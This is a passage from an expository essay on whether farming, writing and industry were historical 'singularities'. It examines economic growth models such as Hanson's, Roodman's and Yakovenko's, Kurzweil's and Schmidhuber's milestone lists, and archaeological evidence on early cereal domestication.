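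Farrell develops the part about inhuman systems, but in his version the people who fail to understand these systems are the ones living with them. *Vico's Singularity*, an essay published in Programmable Mutter shortly after Vinge's death, starts from the philosopher Giambattista Vico's view that people can understand what they have made, including history. Farrell contrasts this with Franz Kafka's heroes, who struggle with mechanisms too large and complex for anyone to grasp. He thinks that we will never fully understand our markets and bureaucracies, and that today's debates about the Singularity are "so many footnotes" to the perplexity that the industrial revolution caused. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, similarly calls such institutions "slow-AIs" and argues that their scale and impersonality make them both powerful and opaque.

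Farrell describes a society that baffles its own members as well as people who lived before it. If he is right, a forager in a modern city would have far more to learn than the residents, but the residents would not fully understand it either. The forager's confusion is then harder to use as the mark of a singularity, unless it differs in kind from everyone else's.

A reader commenting under Farrell's essay raises a related possibility, drawn from the historian of ideas Michel Foucault. Someone who lived before modern ideas of madness, sexuality and the prison might struggle to understand how a modern person thinks and feels, and the modern person would struggle just as much to understand them. This gap would differ from the one between people and goldfish because neither side would be cleverer. It would also be more cultural than technological, and Foucault's examples are not inventions.

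DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, adds the economic history that Shalizi's post leaves out. Before about 1800, he writes, an economy worked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. A historian had to look across perhaps five hundred years to see economic change at all, and even then saw mostly cycles. From about 1750 the economy changed so fast that it began to drive the rest of history. For nearly all of history, most people had farmed, herded, spun, dug or built with their hands. In the richest places few people now do such work, and those who do mainly control machines.

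In a later introduction to the same text, DeLong calls the years from 1776 to 1914 "the real singularity in human history". This is hard to reconcile with his 2015 post, which lists language, agriculture and writing but not industry, unless the "perhaps" at the end refers to industry.

DeLong also stresses that the industrial revolution is unfinished. In 2013 only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an income per head above $20,000, and many still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. The claim is therefore easier to test for the industrial revolution than for farming, because people from both sides of it are alive at the same time. Large numbers of villagers have moved to industrial cities and learned to live in them, so the industrial revolution did not put city life beyond their capacity.

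The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson unintentionally makes a similar point. In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, he dates the start of the singularity to five hundred years ago, with printing and the European discovery of the New World, and says that the curve is now flattening. As evidence, he says that his mother and her contemporaries were born into a world lit by fire and pulled by horses or steam, and died in one connected by electronics. But they presumably understood enough at each stage to get by, as Moravec hoped to keep up with the next round of change.

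### Why the lists differ

| Writer | What counts | What the events have in common |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong, 2015 | Language, agriculture, writing, perhaps a fourth now | They changed human life beyond recognition |
| Fabius Maximus | Fire, agriculture, writing; later also industry | They gave people new powers |
| DeLong, 2025 | Tools, language, writing, exchange, science | They let people know or do more, mostly together |
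| Foresight Institute | Agriculture with proto-writing, industry with print and science | New information led to a physical transformation |
| Shalizi | Industry only | It matches the Singularity of science fiction |
| DeLong, 2013 | Industry only | The economy changed within a century, not over many |
| Bisson | The five centuries since print | The world changed within a lifetime |

These writers disagree even about farming, the standard example, and DeLong himself has included it, left it out and passed over it in favour of industry. If they were all applying one test, we would expect them to disagree mainly about borderline cases. The right-hand column explains most of this disagreement. Farming gave people a new power over food, so it qualifies for Fabius Maximus. It is not a means of sharing knowledge, so it is not one of DeLong's five magics, and it took too long to meet a test based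 on centuries or lifetimes.

None of these tests matches the general definition. DeLong's "beyond all recognition" comes closest, but people can fail to recognise something and still understand it. Someone who returns to their home town after forty years may not recognise the streets but still be able to find their way around. The lists are good evidence that thoughtful people regard several past changes as enormous, but much weaker evidence that earlier people could not have understood the results, because hardly any of the writers consider that question.

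The word also has an older and still looser use. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* cites Manuel DeLanda's book *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), which borrows "singularity" from physics and systems theory to mean a critical point at which separate elements come together as a working whole. DeLanda finds such points at many physical scales. Industrialisation could be one, and so could the freezing of water, which is easy to understand.

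### Whether the argument proves too much

If a singularity is anything we can't see past, every age has many of them. The more events the general sense covers, the less we learn about an event by calling it a singularity. The Fabius Maximus post that lists fire, farming and writing also describes the end of the order that followed the Second World War as a singularity "in a limited sense", because we cannot see beyond it. It mentions people who had used the word for peak oil, the moment when world oil production would start to fall.

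The computer scientist Nick Szabo raised this objection to the transhumanists' Singularity. He argued that if it is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market is a "rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. Forecasters have always been bad at forecasting, so he asked what was new about an unpredictable future. The objection is even stronger against the general sense, which defines a singularity only by its effect on people's understanding. Vinge can at least reply that he means the arrival of a superhuman mind, which the stock market is not.

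Some of Szabo's readers replied that he exaggerated how little we can predict. Nobody knows next week's share prices, but investors know roughly how shares behave over decades, and climate scientists' forecasts of warming differ by only a few degrees. A singularity would make even these rough predictions impossible. One reader compared our position to that of a human trying to imagine life with language before it existed.

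Szabo replied that even general forecasts have failed before, and asked how many people in the 1440s had pictured a society where most people could read. He accepted that such changes had transformed life but refused to call them singularities, because they were complicated and developed over time. He also called them "unpredictably unpredictable". Nobody in 1440 could have identified the printing press as what would upset everyone's forecasts, whereas believers in the Singularity claim to know the point beyond which they cannot predict.

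This last distinction applies less well to the general sense, whose defenders can identify past singularities in hindsight without claiming that anyone predicted them. But Szabo's remark about time still applies. He noted that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had called the Singularity a period, not a point, and asked why anyone would then use the word. Shalizi's singularity lasts a long century, and Bisson's lasts five centuries. Farrell and Shalizi have since proposed a longer one. In a 2023 article for *The Economist*, which Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes, they wrote that the true Singularity "began at least two centuries ago", and in 2026 they described AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". If the change is still going on, the 1918 end date no longer holds, and nobody has yet seen the society that follows it.

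A better answer to Szabo is that most ages were not singularities from the viewpoint of the age before. *Faster Than Life*, a book chapter on the future, argues that life mostly returned to what it had been after wars and conquests, because they usually changed people's tools and institutions little. Even abrupt changes such as printing were rare and spread slowly. On this view, the future became very hard to predict only about two centuries ago, when people began to transform transport. DeLong's claim that economies before 1800 barely changed within a century supports the same conclusion. In most places, a farmer in the year 900 would have been right to expect the year 1000 to be much the same.

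So the general sense needn't make every age a singularity. But this defence works better for industry than for farming. If the test is whether people could have predicted the next century by assuming that little would change, they could have done so in most of the centuries in which farming spread, just as they could in the year 900, so those centuries wouldn't count as singularities. To count farming as one, defenders have to let the visitor skip many centuries at once.

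They could instead set the threshold by size and permanence. Musgrave and Nexon (2013) come close to doing this in *Singularity or Aberration?*, part of an exchange with two scholars who had urged international relations to learn from the nineteenth century. They suggest that the century may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the usual centres of power, or a Singularity, in which industry fundamentally changed how politics, culture and economics relate. The contrast implies that a singularity has to last. Farming meets that test well, because farming populations soon became too large to return to foraging. Writing meets it a little less well, at least locally, since Greece lost it for several centuries after the Bronze Age palaces fell.

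If permanence were the only criterion, far too many changes would count as singularities, including the wheel and the button, so the threshold has to come mainly from the size of the change. None of these writers says how large a change has to be. DeLong relies on "beyond all recognition", Fabius Maximus on "radically", and Shalizi on "massive" and "vast". Shalizi's checklist comes closest to a stated test, because a reader can apply it to a change and get an answer. The stock market's daily movements, for example, would clearly fail. But he drew it up with the industrial revolution in mind, and every item calls for judgement.

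One of Szabo's readers suggested using the time before the future becomes "totally baffling", which could at least be measured. Someone moved from 1600 to 1650 would have been less surprised than someone moved from 1960 to 2010, so this time has been getting shorter. The measure is useful for comparing periods, but because the time shortens gradually, we can't use it to identify where one singularity stops and the next begins.

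A fairer way to judge farming is to compare the forager's jump to the city with an earlier jump of the same length. A forager moved from forty thousand years ago to thirty-five thousand years ago would have had to learn a new language and new customs, but would still have found people hunting and gathering in small bands. Moving from the last foragers of Mesopotamia to its first cities would have been far more bewildering, in large part because of farming. This gives farming a good claim to be exceptional. It doesn't do the same for writing, because the forager arrives in a city that has both. The comparison also measures only how much the visitor would have to learn, not whether the visitor could learn it.

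## What growth figures say about past singularities

Robin Hanson identifies past singularities by looking for sudden, lasting jumps in the growth rate of population or the economy. Readers can apply this test by comparing two rates, whereas deciding whether a change was "massive" or "beyond all recognition" is a matter of judgement. By Hanson's count, farming and industry were singularities, but writing was not. Other researchers have looked at much the same figures and see one long acceleration with no separate jumps, and some think the figures for the distant past are too poor to tell.

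### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum opens by comparing a Roman merchant baffled by today's economy with a caveman baffled by Rome's. Hanson then says he expects our grandchildren to see a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. When the article came out, he admitted on his blog that this opening was a bit too bold. He posted the wording of his last draft, in which such a change only "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as those two. He was apparently no more cautious in the draft about the merchant and the caveman, and he never tests that comparison in the article. Growth figures can show how much faster an economy grew, but not whether a visitor could have understood it.

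About two million years ago there were roughly 10,000 protohumans, and just before farming began there were about four million people. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so the population took nearly a quarter of a million years to double on average. From about ten thousand years ago, farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every fifteen years, 60 times as fast as the farming communities did. Hanson calls each long era of roughly steady doubling a growth mode, and each switch between eras a singularity.

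Hanson adds two earlier eras, much more tentatively. These are the growth of animal brains and, before that, perhaps the growth of the universe, which would make four past singularities. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) estimates that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record. But the thing that doubles changes from the universe to brains to people to goods, and a faster rate for one isn't obviously an acceleration of another. Hanson says that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output.

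Hanson deliberately leaves out writing. Whatever started farming and industry, he says, was "far more potent" than textbook examples of great innovations such as fire, writing, computers and plastics. In his account, most inventions only help an economy keep growing at its usual rate, because even a great improvement in one part of a large economy does little for the whole. Only something that affects nearly everything can make the whole economy grow many times faster permanently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above electricity and the internal combustion engine, which transformed many parts of life but did not, on their own, change the nature of civilisation.

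Writing may still have mattered to growth. Growth under farming might have slowed without it, so it may have helped keep the doubling time near 900 years. Industry may also have depended on it. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the new growth mode came from specialists sharing knowledge in this way, and journals require writing. The growth sense dates a singularity by its effect on output, so it leaves out an invention from thousands of years earlier that helped make the singularity possible.

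### How sudden the jumps were

The world's growth rate can jump without a sudden event causing it. Suppose one person in a thousand farms, and the number of farmers doubles every 900 years while the number of foragers hardly changes. After ten doublings, or 9,000 years, there are as many farmers as foragers. For most of that time, the world's population grows at close to the old rate because there are so few farmers. Within a few more doublings, nearly everyone is a farmer and the world's population grows at the farmers' rate, which has stayed the same throughout.

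Adding two economies together like this assumes that they don't affect each other. In the model he prefers, Hanson instead combines an old economy x with a new economy y by the formula

> (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is plain addition. If a is above 1, the new economy replaces the old one and the switch is sharp, as when farmers take over hunting grounds. If a is below 1, the two help each other and the switch is gradual, as when factories make better ploughs and better ploughs free workers for factories. The best fit gives a = 2.4 for farming and a = 0.094 for industry. In that fit, farming overtakes foraging in about 4900 BC, and industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020.

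We can use these numbers to work out how long each singularity lasted. The growth rate took about 2,400 years, from about 6050 to 3650 BC, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between the foraging rate and the farming rate. By the same measure, the industrial switch takes a little over 400 years and is only half finished. Hanson calls the switches sudden because each took less time than the previous economy needed to double. But 2,400 years is about a hundred generations, so nobody living through the farming switch would have noticed a jump. The model puts that switch at least about 2,000 years after people began to farm, because it dates the switch by when farmers came to dominate world output.

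The number of jumps also depends on the formula. When Hanson modelled growth as a sum of exponential terms, three terms fitted badly, so he used four. The extra term doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. He found it hard to interpret, and thinks it appears because a plain sum can't describe a slow switch from one growth rate to another. In this version, industry arrives in two jumps in the growth rate, of about 15 times and 4 times, instead of one. The average errors are almost the same, at 1.8 per cent for the plain sum and 1.7 per cent for the model he prefers.

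Hanson also tested each model as a forecast, using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred model only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial switch forty years too late. The figures therefore give no strong reason to count one industrial jump rather than two. Neither model has an extra jump near the invention of writing, but both leave out fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which could easily hide a modest effect of writing.

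### Why the article says "a week to a month"

Hanson uses the past jumps to forecast the next one, but his arithmetic looks wrong at first. If an economy that doubles every fifteen years speeds up 60 times, it will double every three months, and if it speeds up 250 times, about every three weeks. Hanson instead writes that it would double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

The likely reason is that the estimate starts from 6.3 years, the doubling time his paper gives for industry alone, rather than the fifteen-year doubling time we observe. The paper's preferred model treats the switch to industry as unfinished, so the observed figure blends industry with the slower economy before it. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 gives about nine days, and dividing it by 60 gives 38 days, which is roughly a week to a month. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson likewise writes that the world is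 slowly approaching a "real industry doubling time of about six years".

But if industry doubles every six years, it grows about 150 times as fast as farming, not 60. The article seems to take its smallest jump from the fifteen-year figure and its starting point from the six-year figure. Using six years throughout gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, as in the paper, while using fifteen gives three weeks to three months. An early announcement of the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), gave one month to four years.

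These differences matter for the past as well as the future. The industrial jump is by far the better documented of the two, yet estimates of its size still range from 60 to about 150 times, depending on whether one uses the measured growth rate or the rate a model projects growth will approach.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Within each of Hanson's modes, growth is exponential, and the growth rate rises only at the switches between modes. The rival view is that growth has been hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises continuously.

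Let x be the size of a population or an economy, t the time, and k a constant. Exponential growth follows the equation

> dx/dt = kx

so that each year's increase is a fixed share of what is already there. Dividing both sides by x and integrating gives ln x = kt + constant, and therefore

> x = x₀eᵏᵗ

where x₀ is the size at the start. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k. Since x doesn't appear in it, every doubling takes equally long, and x is finite at every date, however distant.

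In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth,

> dx/dt = kx²

The growth rate is now kx, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, and therefore

> x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

The denominator of this fraction shrinks to zero as t approaches 1/(kx₀), so x goes to infinity. Growing from x to 2x takes time 1/(2kx), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

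If both kinds of growth start at 1, and the first doubling takes a hundred years, they go on like this:

| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 200 | 4 | infinite |

If a population's first doubling takes 100 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200. Chalmers's example of computers that design faster computers works the same way. But if the second doubling took a half of the first 100 years, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the population would still be finite at every date even though the doublings kept getting shorter.

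Hyperbolic growth has a plausible explanation, which the economist David Roodman gives in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Two villages that each grow by 1 per cent a year also grow by 1 per cent when counted together, so exponential growth doesn't require people to affect each other. In reality they do, for example by copying each other's inventions. More people have more ideas, those ideas allow more people to live, and the growth rate rises with the population.

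The Foresight Institute essay that counts farming and proto-writing as one event objects that positive feedback produces exponentials, not singularities. This is true of feedback that works like compound interest, but dx/dt = kx² also describes positive feedback, and its solution reaches infinity in finite time. The essay is more convincing when it says that nothing in the physical world can reach infinity.

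It also points out that Hanson's jumps in growth rate would make the economy infinite in a finite time if they continued forever without shrinking. If every era lasts ten doublings, each era's doubling time is a hundredth of the previous era's, and the first doubling time is fifteen years, then the eras last 150 years, eighteen months, five and a half days, and so on, and all of them are over in less than 152 years. Hanson expects physical limits to intervene long before that. The essay favors jumps that shrink by a factor of about four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, after which the economy would double every year. Two past jumps are too few to show which pattern is right, or whether there is a pattern at all.

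The most famous hyperbola reached its end date on 13 November 2026. *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (*Science*, 1960), fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the formula, which is very nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, the middle of that November. The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

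According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve held for about three decades, until the 1990s. The formula required increasingly absurd growth, with the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than eight billion. The formula could still describe the previous twenty centuries well, even though it fails for the twenty-first.

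### One acceleration or several jumps

If growth was hyperbolic all along, there need not have been any past singularities in the growth sense. The same formula would produce slow growth in the Bronze Age, when the population was small, and fast growth in the nineteenth century, when it was large. Few people deny that growth has been much faster in the modern era than in any earlier one, but *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this.

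Roodman makes the most careful case for continuous acceleration. He uses a more general equation,

> dx/dt = sx^(1+B)

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. B = 0 gives exponential growth and B = 1 gives the hyperbola above, but any B greater than zero leads to infinity at a finite date. Roodman also adds random shocks, since an epidemic or a change of climate might delay an invention by a thousand years. He then fits the model to estimates of total world output since 10,000 BC. The best value of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before it. He plots output against the number of years left until 2050, with logarithmic scales, and the points lie so close to a straight line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations".

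Projected forward, Roodman's model gives infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman knows that this is impossible, and takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests. However, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Roodman replies that steady growth is the real puzzle, because economists' models produce it only if they assume it from the start. This is a fair point about theory, but more than a century of steady growth is what we would expect from Hanson's model, not Roodman's.

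Hanson had directly compared a hyperbola with a sum of four exponentials. His best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004, while the sum of exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent. The gap overstates the exponentials' advantage, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a size and a rate for each, and a hyperbola has only two or three. Extra adjustable numbers let a curve fit the data more closely, whether or not it describes what happened.

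In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the data could support either view. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, his informal write-up of a long study of premodern growth, argues against the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output for most of history (the case B = 1). Part of his evidence comes from archaeologists' estimates of population changes, which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These estimates suggest that farming brought separate accelerations in several regions.

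In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth, but he thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely "a hard-to-characterize mess" below some upper limit. He expects that growth before farming was especially messy, because climate and human evolution probably drove most population changes. Roodman replies that Garfinkel has mostly tested the wrong thing, because growth would still accelerate towards infinity if B were 0.55, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration.

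But when Roodman fitted his model to the figures up to 1700, he found that output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, at a level it gave about a one-in-ten chance. From this and similar results he concludes that the revolutions were more than random noise around a smooth curve, and that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". One chance in ten is weak evidence by itself, but it carries more weight because Roodman had tried hardest to explain growth without jumps. He adds that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may reveal no more than informal argument.

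### Newer tests

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist, has since tested the hyperbola again with newer population estimates. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC was close to exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. After 3000 BC it was faster than exponential. He describes both periods with one equation for the population N,

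> dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is exponential. As N rises, the squared term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic, with no jump in between.

This equation stops working in about 1693. The speed of growth quadruples around then, and from 1700 to 2000 the population follows a steeper hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the start of the industrial revolution and to fossil fuels. Since 2000 the population has fallen below this curve, and he expects it to peak. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that hyperbolic growth fits the first 290 years of the industrial era and then reverses.

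Growth in Yakovenko's figures begins to rise above the exponential line at about the time writing appeared. However, the curve bends gradually over thousands of years, and the same formula produces the bend from population size alone, so the timing is not evidence for a writing singularity. Cities, bronze and organised states also date from around this time, and population figures don't distinguish their effects from those of writing.

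The main models differ as follows:

| Source | Figures used | Jumps in the past | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Foerster and colleagues | Population over 2,000 years | None | 2026 |
| Hanson, preferred model | World output over two million years | Farming and industry | None |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | None in the model | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | Population since 10,000 BC | One, about 1693 | 2030, but he expects a peak |

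The date at which growth would become infinite also depends on the data. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. Like Yakovenko, they thought the world would move into a new regime before then, and they noted that population growth had already peaked in 1970.

The evidence for an industrial jump is fairly good. Hanson and Yakovenko both find one, using different quantities and equations, and Roodman's model works less well without it. Shalizi counts this same change as the only singularity, though for other reasons.

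Farming is harder to judge, because most of these studies begin when farming does or later, so they have no earlier growth rate to compare. Hanson's series goes back much further but has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The first comes from researchers using genetic evidence, who also accepted the second, an older estimate. They could not reject exponential growth from two million years ago until 10,000 BC, which is much weaker than finding it. Even so, the average growth rate before farming must have been very low, or there would have been far more than four million people when farming began. If the doubling time after farming was 1,900 years rather than 900, growth still sped up by a factor of about 120, rather than 250.

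An average can hide large swings, though. Foragers moving into empty country may have doubled their numbers within a few generations, then lost those gains in the next ice age or drought. In that case, populations could always grow quickly, and farming changed how long they could keep it up. Farming would still have produced a lasting jump in the long-run growth rate, so it would pass Hanson's test, but the foraging era would not have been a steady growth mode.

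### Milestones and memory

Another way to look for acceleration is to list great events and measure the gaps between them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology speeds up because people use each generation of it to build the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he supports this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart plots, on logarithmic scales, how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to arrive, and the points fall near a straight line. Kurzweil considers these milestones steps towards a single future singularity rather than singularities themselves.

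The gaps between milestones will tend to shrink towards the present in any list that has few entries for the remote past and many for recent times. If the latest milestone is close to the present, the one that followed an event a thousand years ago must have come within a thousand years, while the one that followed an event a million years ago might have taken hundreds of thousands.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber produced an especially neat list and then explained why readers should distrust it. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, takes 2040 as an end point and a human lifetime as eighty years. He then counts back 512 lifetimes, 256, 128 and so on, halving the distance each time. This is the same pattern as the halving doubling times of hyperbolic growth, and it converges on 2040 in the same way. The dates work out as follows, with some of the events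 he places at each:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁹ = 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 2⁸ = 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 2⁷ = 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 2⁶ = 64 | 3080 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 2⁵ = 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 2⁴ = 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China; Islamic science spreads |
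| 2³ = 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Western printing, Reformation |
| 2² = 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, the structure of DNA |

The dates of farming and writing both fit the series. Schmidhuber calls writing the most important invention of recorded history, since it made recorded history possible, but Hanson's test leaves it out. A later version, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), extends the series to 2020, when many computers were to have more raw power than a human brain, and to 2030, when self-improving machines might start a runaway process.

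Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. This is generous for the early entries, giving about a thousand years either way for agriculture and about four thousand for the spread of modern humans. Some later entries are off by more than 10 per cent. Ten per cent of eight lifetimes is 64 years, so the events of 1400 should fall between 1336 and 1464. Western printing falls within that range, but the Reformation began in the 1510s. Most entries also contain several events, and an author who can choose among the events of a few centuries will nearly always find something important close to the right date.

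He acknowledges that he has a motive for noticing patterns that fit, since he was born in 1963, would very much like to see the end point, and can't expect to live long after 2040. He also imagines a historian in 1525 finding a similar pattern. Western printing began around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the gaps keep halving, history converges in 1540.

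Schmidhuber suggests that such lists may reflect how people remember the past. Perhaps individuals and societies give equal memory to ever longer periods as they look further back. The time between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space in history books as the time between four and eight lifetimes ago, although it is only half as long. Anyone who listed the main events would find them closer together towards the present, no matter when they made the list. This would explain why there have always been people predicting that the end is near.

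The explanation applies to Kurzweil's chart too. Kurzweil used other people's lists of events to avoid picking convenient ones himself, but Schmidhuber objects that these lists are all modern and probably share the same bias. A better check would be to compare lists from several centuries. If history is really converging, lists from 1525 and 2005 should point to the same date, but if memory produces the pattern, each list should point to a date soon after it was written.

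## How suddenly farming and writing arrived

Lists of milestones give farming and writing a single date each, but archaeologists can trace both changes step by step, and most of the steps took far longer than a lifetime. Growth figures show only how quickly populations grew, and in Hanson's preferred model even that rate took about 2,400 years to change. To find out whether anyone lived through an abrupt change, we need to know what people were doing during these transitions.

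A change is *large* if life at the end of it was very different from life at the start. It is *fast* if it took little time compared with the era before it. Someone *experiences it as a break* if they grow up in one way of life and grow old in another. A harbour that silts up over a thousand years and becomes a wheat field has changed a great deal, but no fisherman lived long enough to see the whole change. A change that took two centuries might look fast to an archaeologist, but it lasted eight generations of twenty-five years each, and most of the people who lived during it saw neither its beginning nor its end.

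### Cereals before farming

About 23,000 years ago, when the last ice age was at its coldest, foragers lived on the shore of the Sea of Galilee at a place now called Ohalo II. The lake rose soon after they left and buried the camp under silt, which preserved six brush huts, a slab for grinding wild cereals and about 150,000 charred seeds and fruits. The date is secure. *Composite Sickles and Cereal Harvesting Methods at 23,000-Years-Old Ohalo II, Israel* reports more than fifty radiocarbon dates for the site, and most of those from the camp itself fall between 22,500 and 23,500 years ago.

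In *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015) argue that the campers tried growing cereals on a small scale. Part of their evidence is how the ears had broken. A ripe wild ear shatters to drop its grain, leaving smooth scars on the pieces of stalk, while a domestic ear holds its grain until someone threshes it, leaving rough scars. In wild barley, about one scar in ten is rough. At Ohalo II, 36 per cent of 320 pieces of barley and 25 per cent of 148 pieces of wheat had rough scars. Early harvesting doesn't easily explain this, because wild barley cut green still tends to break cleanly when it dries. The excavators also found flint blades with a gloss from cutting cereal stems, and nearly 16,000 seeds from plants that are now weeds. Three quarters of the seeds came from corn cleavers, which today rarely grows in the region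 outside cultivated fields.

The weeds are the weaker part of the case for cultivation at Ohalo II. Weide, Hodgson, Leschner and their co-workers surveyed wild cereal stands in the southern Levant and found plants there that archaeologists had treated as signs of early fields. They object particularly to identifying plants only to the genus. Most of the Ohalo II seeds were preserved well enough for botanists to identify the species, so the objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Snir and colleagues don't claim that the cereals were domestic, and they have no evidence that anyone continued planting afterwards.

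Even if the campers only gathered, people were cutting and grinding the ancestors of wheat and barley about 11,000 years, or 440 generations, before farming began. If the campers also planted some, people had the idea of planting, and apparently lost it, long before it changed how anyone lived.

Village life also came before fields. Archaeologists commonly assumed that the earliest settled communities of southwest Asia, which date from about 11,500 to 10,000 years ago, lived by farming. The University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic* describes how Alexander Weide's team tested that assumption. The team recorded which weeds grow in tilled fields and which in natural stands of wild cereals, then compared both with plant remains from some of the oldest villages in what are now Palestine and Syria. The villagers' cereals had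 come from untilled ground, which supported such communities for more than a thousand years.

In southwest Asia people settled before they farmed, and the people of Ohalo II already lived in one place all year round. This is a problem for the usual argument that farming was a singularity, in which permanent settlement is a result of farming.

### How slowly the crops changed

*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) compares two sites in southern Jordan, Sharara and el-Hemmeh. In the older layers at both sites, from before 8700 BC, the barley and emmer wheat are wild. At el-Hemmeh between 7500 and 7000 BC, both crops are mostly the domestic kind, which doesn't shatter. The two settlements at el-Hemmeh are about 1,200 years, or 48 human generations, apart, so someone who dug only there might think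 that domestic crops had arrived all at once.

The same research removes what had looked like an early step toward farming. Some of the older barley grains are as large as domestic ones, which archaeologists had taken as a sign of tilling, on the theory that bigger seeds do better when a plough or hoe buries them deep. Whitlam and colleagues measured carbon isotopes in single grains, which show how much water a plant had while the grain was growing. The larger barley grains had generally grown in wetter conditions, and the weeds among the cereals suggested that nobody regularly tilled the soil. Water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh, but this still means that some grains could reach domestic size in a single wet season, without any breeding.

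The loss of shattering is a better guide, because it is genetic. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, estimate that wheat, barley and rice took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to lose the trait, or 80 to 160 human generations. Nature Middle East (2014) reports that the team of archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller, a co-author who has done much of the work behind such estimates, found similarly slow change in various parts of the world, and that seed size changed even more slowly than shattering.

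At the fast end, the share of non-shattering ears would have risen from 10 to 90 per cent in 2,000 years, an average of one percentage point per generation. A grower would have had to count thousands of ears in youth and thousands more in old age to be sure anything had changed.

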